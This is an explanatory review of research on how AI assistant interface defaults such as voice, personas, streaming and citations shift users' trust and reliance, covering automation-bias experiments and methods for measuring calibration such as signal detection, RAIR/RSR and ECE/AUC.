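# How interface defaults affect whether users trust AI answers correctly

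## Trust, reliance and calibration, and how an interface changes them

An interface default is a setting that applies unless the user changes it. In AI assistants such as ChatGPT, defaults can determine whether an answer arrives as text or speech, all at once or piece by piece, with its sources visible or behind a click, and whether the product has a human first name. A default can change how much people believe an answer without changing whether the answer is right. Psychologists and engineers studied much the same problem in cockpits and control rooms long before today's assistants existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from their work.

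When a person asks whether a discounted train ticket is refundable, an assistant might answer no. One version of the product shows the answer as text on a plain page, while another speaks it in a warm voice called Clara. Both versions are equally likely to be right because the same model wrote the same words. Hearing the answer may reasonably change how long the person needs to take it in, or how pleasant the exchange is, but it should not, by itself, change how likely they think it is that the ticket is refundable.

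The one legitimate reason for belief to differ between the two versions is evidence about the answer. On the page, the person can reread the second sentence, notice that it contradicts the first, and reasonably start to doubt both. Clara's warmth should not change what the person believes, because it isn't evidence about train tickets.

### Trust and reliance

Reliability is how often a system's answers are right on a given kind of task. Trust is a user's belief or feeling that the system will be right, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects an answer.

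Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argue for distinguishing trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, which shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it isn't worth the effort. Workload and confidence in one's own skill can also prevent reliance. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

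Lee and See describe cases of both too much and too little reliance on automation. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a faulty navigation system uncorrected for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Users of an AI assistant overrely on it when they accept wrong answers and underrely on it when they reject right ones.

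A made-up example shows why both overreliance and underreliance need counting. An assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right. A user accepts 40 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. After the product team gives the assistant a friendlier voice, the user accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Underreliance (rejecting right answers) has halved from 40 cases to 20, and overreliance (accepting wrong answers) has doubled from 5 to 10. The user makes 15 more good decisions per 100 answers but is no better at discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The acceptance rate rose by 25 percentage points for both right answers (from 50% to 75%) and wrong ones (from 25% to 50%), so the gap between the two rates is unchanged. The new voice is an improvement unless accepting a wrong answer does more than four times the damage of rejecting a right one.

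### Calibration and resolution

Calibration is the match between a user's trust or reliance and the system's reliability. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust is well calibrated along the diagonal, while the area above it represents overtrust and the area below it distrust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) prefer to call distrust "undertrust", to emphasize what an overcautious user misses.

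Resolution, which is separate from calibration, is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time about grammar and 55% of the time about local tax rules, and a user asks about each equally often. A user who puts the chance of a right answer at 75% every time is perfectly calibrated on average but has no resolution. They waste effort checking grammar and take bad tax advice. A user who says 99% for grammar and 65% for tax overtrusts the assistant on both but is much better off, because they know which answers to check. A designer who measures only average trust can therefore get a good result even when users can't tell which answers to check.

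Lee and See add specificity, or whether people's trust is tied to particular functions of a machine and changes with its capability from moment to moment. This matters a lot for a general assistant because people use the same text box for questions about grammar and tax.

People vary their trust, but not always according to how reliable the answers are. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and its hallucinations (plausible statements that are false). One respondent trusted the information fully where a mistake would not matter, and 70–80% where it had to be correct. Ryser and colleagues count this kind of adjustment as calibration, but it doesn't quite fit Lee and See's definition. High stakes are a good reason to check an answer, but they don't make it less likely to be right, so they should change how much people rely on it and not how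 much they trust it.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in a machine on information about its performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose it was built for. The display affects what users believe about all three. Chatbot users often never learn whether an answer was right, so they probably have little information about performance, and whatever else is on the screen can influence their trust more.

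### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the machine when it is wrong.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both in 1999. Skitka described the set-up in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students at a simplified flight simulator used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half of them also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never would.

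The correct reading was always on the same screen as the aid. On six of 100 events, the aid gave no alert. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (about 3%). On six other occasions, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students obeyed an average of 3.92 of these directives (65%), and only one student obeyed none.

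The aid still helped overall because it was usually right. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. On the questionnaire, students who used the aid estimated its reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%. Their stated trust was too low, even though they relied on the aid far too much when it was wrong. A designer who had only surveyed them would have concluded that they needed reassurance.

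Stated trust still correlated with behavior. Students who thought the aid gave bad directives more often also obeyed fewer of them, a correlation of −0.44. (The report's text reverses this relationship, but its table is clear.) Commission errors correlated more strongly (0.66) with the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. Asking users about that feeling seems better than asking whether they trust the aid.

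Pilots did no better in the simulated flights described in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Beforehand, the experimenters reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. When a false engine-fire message appeared, almost all of them still shut down an engine. Afterwards, they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

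In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Neither adding the word "Verify" to every directive nor adding a second crew member made a measurable difference, and telling students that they must verify did not reliably help. Explaining automation bias and its two errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the wider literature and attributed much of the problem to attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

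In these experiments, it is unclear whether a person who obeyed a wrong directive never looked at the gauge, or looked and believed the machine over it. The difference matters for screen design because displaying the evidence more prominently can help someone who never looked, but will do little for someone who saw it and discounted it.

### The same bias with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six.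 About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. For the leading diagnosis alone, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%. The researchers wrote the errors into the advice themselves, so the result is mainly about how physicians respond to flawed advice and depends less on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

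It is less clear how much of the gap is due to bias, because the comparison group had good advice rather than none. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help on three cases than a colleague in the other group, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. To show that bad advice leaves people worse off than no advice, an experiment needs a group without AI.

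*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included that baseline. Across three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave set reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and offered an optional chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot accurate on some puzzles and faulty on others, at random. In the first experiment, accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the no-AI baseline when the chatbot was right and fell 15 points below it when the chatbot was wrong. That 15-point drop is the harm that the physicians' trial could not isolate. The two figures don't fairly measure discrimination, because the baseline limits how far accuracy can rise or fall. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors. The pattern persisted when people were paid for correct answers and given feedback on each puzzle.

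None of this establishes that chatbots are worse in this respect than older machines. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the plausible worry that fluent, assured prose leads people to defer to an answer more than its content deserves, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly. The review's clearest figures come from a simulated system that gave only category labels, with no prose. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with its help. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

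### Four routes from interface to belief

Beyond the effect of a bare label, an interface might change how much users believe an answer in four main ways, without changing the answer itself.

Human-like cues in an interface, such as a voice, a portrait, a first name or a typing indicator, can lead users to attribute human traits to the system, which is called anthropomorphism. Lee and See hold that people respond to technology socially and that trust comes from feeling and analogy as well as analysis. Aviation Today reports two explanations from Skitka that are relevant here: people make less effort when they share a task with what feels like a teammate, and they defer to what feels like an authority. Ryser and colleagues note that anthropomorphism may produce too much trust or too little, depending on what users expect.

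A pause, a progress message or a scrolling display of intermediate steps can seem to show how much work went into an answer. People may value an answer more when they have watched work go into it, an effect known as the labour illusion. But a pause may come from hard computation or a busy server, and the user usually can't tell which.

Interfaces also affect how easily a user can inspect an answer. A reader can compare the first line of a written answer with the last because the text stays on the page, while speech is gone once spoken. Streaming, which shows an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, falls between the two because the text stays but the reader may be rushing to keep up.

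The last route is the effort needed to check an answer. A link beside a claim lets the user check it in seconds, while a claim with no source leaves the user to search from scratch. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Among answers that made a checkable claim and got a relevant reply, 31.9% invoked research, experts or another outside authority, and 1.33% contained a written web address. Saved records may lack some links that users saw on screen, but the gap is very wide.

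These routes should not all have the same effect. A portrait or a progress bar looks the same beside a wrong answer as beside a right one, so it probably shifts acceptance of both, like Clara's voice. Making answers easier to inspect and check can improve discrimination, because it gives users evidence that differs between right and wrong answers.

That is only a prediction, and one feature can affect trust in several ways at once. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians an assistant that displayed its sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In some cases, though, a physician started with the right answer and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases when they judged that none of the citations supported the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 when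 they judged that at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, citations meant to make answers easy to check may also have given physicians a reason to believe the assistant.

### Why the default carries so much weight

A setting's effect across all users is roughly its effect on one user multiplied by the share of users who have it on. Suppose a spoken persona makes people accept 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers they see. If it is on by default and 90% of users leave it on, users accept 90,000 more of every million wrong answers. If it is off by default and 10% turn it on, they accept 10,000 more. This assumes that all users would react alike and see wrong answers equally often. The share of users who keep a default differs between products, so it has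 to be measured from each product's own logs.

Evidence on how often people check answers is also relevant, because checking takes some of the same initiative as changing a setting. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges where they could have done so, though the records do not show which users checked the answer elsewhere.

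A more basic problem with a menu of options is that the users a default harms most are poorly placed to correct it. They would have to notice that a voice makes them too trusting before they would turn it off for that reason. People who accept a wrong answer usually haven't noticed that it is wrong, and in Shaw and Nave's experiments they ended up more confident.

### Interface and wording

An assistant can also sway people through its wording, such as a confident tone, a hedge or an appeal to experts. Wording is part of the answer, and the interface is everything around it. For example, the phrase "according to the official notice" is wording, but a link to the notice is part of the interface. Different people in a company often control the two, since the wording comes largely from the model's training and instructions. They also differ in how they could help calibration. A hedge can in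 principle give information about a particular answer, because it can appear on shaky answers and not on solid ones, whereas an interface feature like the assistant's first name is the same for every answer.

Experiments often change delivery and wording together, because human-like delivery tends to come with different words. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose a diagnosis for a described patient, heard spoken advice from an AI in either a human-like or a machine-like voice, and chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the advice contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed, and the voice made no detectable difference. But only the human-like voice had audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm", and hesitations can make a speaker sound less sure. The warmth of the voice may have raised belief while the hesitations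 lowered it, and the experiment could not have distinguished this from no effect. The researchers also did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the result shows how much the advice persuaded people but not whether their trust was well calibrated.

A cleaner test would have each voice read the script both with and without hesitations, and would include some advice known to be right and some known to be wrong. Comparisons on a live product can be even more confounded, because switching from text to voice may also bring shorter answers or a different model, which changes reliability along with delivery.

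## Measuring whether users are calibrated

The calculations about Clara's voice were easy because the example gave the right answers. In a live product, nobody has marked which answers are right, and a log of what users accepted looks much the same whether the advice was good or bad. To measure calibration, a tester has to set up a situation where they already know the right answers.

### Running the test

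The tester chooses tasks with known answers, includes wrong AI answers at a known rate, and records each person's judgement before and after they see the AI's answer. The tester then scores the cases where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong. To compare two defaults, the tester assigns people to them at random.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) followed most of these steps. The researchers asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, whether the asking price of a car was reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings using photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the correct verdict for every listing without seeing the AI's verdicts. The researchers generated all the AI's verdicts in advance, so people with different interfaces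 got the same advice.

The test tasks should resemble what the product's users do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used novices and nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. People who know nothing about a subject can do little except accept the AI's answer or guess, so testing them is a poor guide to how a tax adviser will treat answers about tax.

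Recording a user's judgement before showing the AI's answer makes it possible to tell whether the answer changed anything, since someone who accepts a right answer may have known it already. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this before-and-after design, but it has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may cling to their first answer, and that in many real settings nobody makes a decision before consulting the AI. The second point surely applies to chatbots, which people often consult because they don't have an answer yet.

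The alternative is a separate group that works without AI, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to use such a group to estimate the acceptance rate for a group of users, though not for an individual. The estimate is the change that the advice produced divided by the largest change it could have produced. If 60% of people get a question right alone and 80% get it right after correct advice, the advice raised accuracy by 20 points out of a possible 40, so the estimated acceptance rate is 50%.

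Researchers have to plan how to include wrong answers in a test because good assistants don't make enough of them. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a person who sees 16 answers will on average see fewer than one mistake. Mishra and colleagues therefore picked listings so that exactly a quarter of the verdicts were wrong. Collecting the model's own mistakes, as they did, is better than inventing some, which may be easier or harder to spot. A test with many mistakes can make people warier than they would be with the real product. Withholding feedback until the end reduces this problem, though some people will notice the mistakes anyway.

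### Acceptance rates and signal detection

Two numbers do most of the work. $H$ is the acceptance rate for right answers and $F$ is the acceptance rate for wrong ones:

$$H = \frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all right answers}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

Overreliance is $F$, and underreliance is $1-H$. The simplest measure of discrimination is $H-F$. It is zero for someone who accepts every answer or rejects every answer, and it averages zero for someone who decides by coin toss.

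If the AI is right a share $p$ of the time, the share of all answers that users handle correctly is

$$\text{total appropriate reliance} = pH + (1-p)(1-F)$$

In a task with only two possible verdicts, this is the same as the accuracy of people's final decisions.

The trouble with $H-F$ is that it can change when a user becomes more or less lenient, even if their ability to judge answers stays the same. Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell a signal from noise, separates leniency from ability. It supposes that every answer leaves the user with some impression of how sound it is. Right answers leave a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the user accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a threshold. If both sets follow bell curves of the same width, then

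$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold. It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the averages and negative when the user is lenient.

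A user with a $d'$ of 1 and a threshold midway ($c=0$) accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, a difference of 38 points. If the same user becomes much more lenient ($c=-1$), they accept 93% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones, and the difference falls to 24 points even though they are just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues for using $d'$ and $c$ on the grounds that accuracy and agreement rates can hide a shift in the threshold.

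$z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%, which is a problem because a person who sees only four wrong answers may well accept all four. The usual correction is to add half a case to the number accepted and one case to the number seen, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people can tell AI teammates from human ones.

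### A worked example

The simplest interface in the used-car study showed only the AI's overall verdict. The most detailed one added a verdict based on the photographs alone and another based on the specifications alone, and briefly explained all three. Sixty people used each interface. Those using the detailed one accepted more of the AI's correct verdicts (77.4%, compared with 67.8% for the simplest) but overrode fewer of its wrong ones (35.4%, compared with 43.8%).

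| Measure | Plain interface | Detailed interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted ($H$) | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted ($F$) | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Difference ($H-F$) | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Criterion ($c$) | −0.31 | −0.56 |
| Total appropriate reliance | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The totals weight the two kinds of verdict by how common they were. The total is 0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8 = 61.8 for the plain interface and 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4 = 66.9 for the detailed one. The sensitivities are 0.462 − 0.156 ≈ 0.31 and 0.752 − 0.375 ≈ 0.38.

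The detailed interface clearly changed how readily people agreed with the verdicts, but it hardly changed their sensitivity. Each group judged 720 right verdicts and 240 wrong ones, which gives the difference in $d'$ (0.07) a standard error of roughly 0.14, so it could easily be chance. Even that standard error is too low, because the wrong verdicts came from just 16 listings. A product team that looked only at the totals would see a gain of five points and ship the detailed interface.

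Schoeffer and colleagues give a formula that shows how much agreement alone is worth. If users accept a share $A$ of all answers and cannot tell right from wrong at all, their expected accuracy is

$$pA + (1-p)(1-A)$$

With an AI that is right 75% of the time, this comes to 25% plus half of $A$. People with the plain interface accepted 64.9% of all verdicts, so they would have scored about 57.5% if they had accepted right and wrong verdicts at the same rate. People with the detailed interface accepted 74.1% and would have scored about 62.1%. Agreeing more often therefore accounts for about 4.6 of the 5.1 points gained. Mishra and colleagues, using a different method, also conclude that the interfaces differed in how often people followed the AI but not in how well they told good advice from bad.

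Both groups would have scored higher, at 75%, by accepting every AI verdict. Across the whole study, people overrode a right verdict in 20.8% of cases and a wrong one in 9.7%, so an override was about twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to fix one. An interface that makes people accept everything still isn't ideal, because they would catch none of the AI's mistakes.

The gain also depends on the AI being fairly reliable. The detailed interface raised acceptance of right verdicts by 9.6 points and acceptance of wrong ones by 8.4, so it does better overall only if

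$$9.6\,p > 8.4\,(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must be above 8.4/18, or about 47%. If the AI were right less often than that, the detailed interface would do worse than the plain one. Few products are so unreliable overall, but an assistant that is right 90% of the time on average may be right 40% of the time on some obscure kind of question, and the same default applies to both. The calculation assumes that people would accept answers at the same rates from a worse AI. They might not, particularly if they found out about its mistakes.

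Which interface is better also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Per 100 verdicts, users of the detailed interface reject 7.2 fewer right verdicts but accept 2.1 more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong verdict does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the plain interface is better even at 75%.

Mishra and colleagues also found that the extra agreement with the AI came almost entirely from listings where its photograph and specification verdicts matched. On those listings, showing users the two verdicts raised acceptance of right overall verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut overrides of wrong ones from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the two verdicts differed, showing them changed almost nothing. Users seem to have taken a match as confirmation and ignored a mismatch. But a match was no evidence that the overall verdict was right, because the researchers had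 arranged the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time either way. In a deployed system, a match might predict that an answer is right, and then some of this extra trust would be justified.

### Relative AI reliance and self-reliance

The used-car study did not record people's judgements before they saw the AI's verdict, so it cannot show how many changed their minds. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures for studies that record this first judgement. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong.

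$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the user began right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Both measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal. They leave out every case where the AI's answer matches the user's first judgement, because such cases don't show whether the user relied on the AI or on themselves. That is reasonable, but an assistant that confirms a user's mistake may stop them from looking further, and neither measure would detect that harm.

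Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants classified each review alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. For about half of the participants, the interface also highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline statistically significant increase, while RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%.

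In the group without highlighting, people mostly kept their first answer whether or not the AI was right. They switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time (an RSR of 71.9%) and to right advice 29.6% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could tell when the AI was wrong, but a general reluctance to switch is a simpler explanation and fits the figures better. A high RSR can reflect stubbornness and a high RAIR can reflect gullibility, so both measures are needed to show whether people can tell right advice from wrong.

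With highlighting, the switching rates were 38.9% for right advice and 30.6% for wrong advice. Going by the test statistics Schemmer and colleagues report, the gap between the two rates grew by about 7 points, which suggests better discrimination, but the standard error was about 6, so the data don't rule out an equal rise in both. Schemmer and colleagues argue that discrimination must have improved, since a general rise in agreement would have lowered RSR significantly, but failing to detect a drop is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

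### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

A tester can learn more by asking users how likely they think an answer is to be right than by recording only whether they accept or reject it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared such estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see those probabilities.

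The comparison uses two scores. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m \rvert$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The other score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The calibration gap is the difference between the user's ECE and the model's, and the discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs.

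The grammar and tax example from the previous section shows why a tester needs both scores. The user who always says 75% has an ECE of zero but an AUC of only 0.5 (counting ties as half). The user who says 99% for grammar and 65% for tax is off by 4 points on grammar and 10 on tax, so their ECE is 7 points, but their AUC is about 0.77.

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, each participant read the model's explanations for 40 answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The estimates of people who read the default explanations had AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and these people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The experiments used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, so the gaps may be different today.

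Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50–63% of them right. A person who had learned from everyday use that chatbots usually answer such questions correctly would look overconfident in this test without having misjudged the product. This affects AUC less because AUC depends on how people rank the answers, not on how high they rate them.

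A further experiment compared long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, with short ones, with a median of 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in answers with long ones, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. This matches the used-car result, though here the measure was confidence ratings rather than decisions. A product that gives long answers by default may also raise users' confidence without helping them judge which answers are right.

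Steyvers and colleagues also found that both gaps narrowed when the phrase matched the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared mainly on answers the model was unsure about. They selected the matching cases afterwards rather than running a new experiment. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, though. They could tell that an answer was shaky but had only their own limited knowledge to use instead, so better discrimination helps most when users can check other sources.

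### Trust questionnaires

A questionnaire is far cheaper than any of these methods. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires and tests for people who use generative AI, describes a three-question trust scale whose scores change when researchers make a system more or less trustworthy and predict whether people intend to rely on it. The review warns that a high or low score alone does not show good judgement. A score of 6 out of 7 may be too high for one product and too low for another.

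How much people trust an AI can also differ from how much they rely on it. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting made people more willing to take correct advice, but average trust was about the same with highlighting (4.40 out of 7) as without it (4.45). In a test of PaperTrail, an interface that links an AI's claims to evidence, trust fell but reliance did not. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little faith in AI's competence but relied on it heavily.

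Pooling users of different interfaces can reverse the correlation between trust and reliance. Across all participants in *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more also followed its advice more (a correlation of 0.43). Within each of the three groups that got different explanations, the correlation was negative, although in one group it was too weak to distinguish from zero. A designer who used the overall figure to predict how more trust would affect reliance under one of those interfaces could get the direction wrong.

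How well a survey predicts reliance depends on what it asks. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game in which relying on an AI gained points if it was right and lost points if it was wrong, while choosing to look up the answer later scored zero. When the AI began some replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", ratings of its warmth rose by 33% and ratings of its competence by 8%, but reliance rose by only 1.7%. Differences in reliance between groups of players tracked perceived competence more closely than perceived warmth. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust and found that only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance. A survey about a new voice or portrait should therefore ask whether the assistant seems competent, and not count a rise in warmth as a rise in reliance.

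The trivia game improves on the accept-or-reject tests by making checking a separate option. But players never saw the AI's answer, only an opening such as "I'm certain it's...", so the game can measure how much people rely on the AI but not how well they judge what it tells them.

### Agreement rates

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two common measures of agreement. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right, and the agreement fraction also counts cases where the user would have given the same answer anyway.

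Users can accept 70% of the answers from an AI that is right 70% of the time and still be poorly calibrated, as Schoeffer and colleagues show. Suppose the AI answers ten yes-or-no questions, seven of them correctly, and the user accepts seven answers. If those are the seven right ones, every final decision is correct. If the user instead accepts all three wrong answers and four of the right ones, only 40% of the final decisions are correct.

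Combined with other figures, the agreement fraction becomes much more useful. In a two-option task, a tester who knows the AI's accuracy, the users' final accuracy and how often they agreed can recover everything else:

$$\text{right answers accepted, as a share of all answers} = \frac{\text{agreement} + \text{AI accuracy} + \text{final accuracy} - 1}{2}$$

For the plain used-car interface, the share of all verdicts that were both right and accepted is (0.649 + 0.75 + 0.618 − 1)/2, or about 51%. Dividing this by the AI's accuracy of 75% gives the 67.8% acceptance rate for right verdicts.

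On a live product, the agreement rate is often the only one of these figures available. If it jumps after a default changes while the model stays the same, the new default has probably changed what people do, and it is worth testing whether they now accept more right answers, more wrong ones or both. An agreement rate taken from chat logs is also partly guesswork. Biswas and Lin note that a conversation records what users say next but reveals little about their beliefs or later decisions. For example, someone who types "thanks" may go on to act on the answer or check it elsewhere.

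## Choosing between text and voice

Designers of a voice mode decide whether the system speaks its answers and how human it sounds. Adding speech changes how easily users can inspect an answer, while replacing a flat synthetic voice with a warm one changes only users' impression of the speaker. The evidence that voice misleads people is mostly about adding speech, and the evidence on human-sounding voices is weaker and more mixed.

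### Adding speech to an answer

In the largest of these experiments, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024), 2,165 US adults put 20 preset questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking to what looked like a language model. Everyone read the same answers on screen, and about half also heard a synthetic voice speak them. People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were about as likely as those who only read the answers to say they would check one elsewhere.

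The effect on accuracy ratings was small. Based on the statistical model's coefficients, a typical participant called about 38% of answers "completely accurate" with the voice and 33% without it. Cohn and colleagues report a standard error of 0.004, but the variation between participants in the same model implies at least 0.03. With a standard error of 0.03, the effect is about three standard errors from zero, so it is probably real but much less certain than it appears in the published table. The experiment also did not vary whether the answers were right, and if they were all right, the voice moved people's ratings closer to the truth.

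Cohn and colleagues also varied whether each answer began with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Using "I" did not make the system seem more human, and on average it did not change accuracy ratings. However, it made answers about medications seem slightly more accurate and less risky to rely on, and answers about careers slightly less accurate and more risky. Cohn and colleagues suggest that designers consider alternatives to "I", but the medication result only weakly supports this, because the career result points the other way. The test was also weak, because the pronoun appeared only in an opening phrase that people may have learnt to skip.

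An experiment can show whether voice affects how well people tell true answers from false ones only if it includes some false ones. *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) reports two such experiments, each with about 400 people living in Germany. Each person got six answers, three of which contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Half of the participants read the answers in the style of search results, and the other half heard the same words from a smart speaker. Everyone rated how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimates from the paper's statistical models.

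| Answers | Read | Heard | Change with voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, first experiment | 5.73 | 5.85 | +0.12 |
| Inaccurate, first experiment | 5.16 | 5.49 | +0.33 |
| Accurate, second experiment | 5.75 | 5.86 | +0.11 |
| Inaccurate, second experiment | 5.25 | 5.55 | +0.30 |

Voice made inaccurate answers more credible, but the increase for accurate answers was smaller and could have been due to chance in both experiments. The credibility gap between accurate and inaccurate answers was 0.57 for readers and 0.36 for listeners in the first experiment, and 0.50 for readers and 0.31 for listeners in the second. The gap was therefore more than a third smaller for listeners in both.

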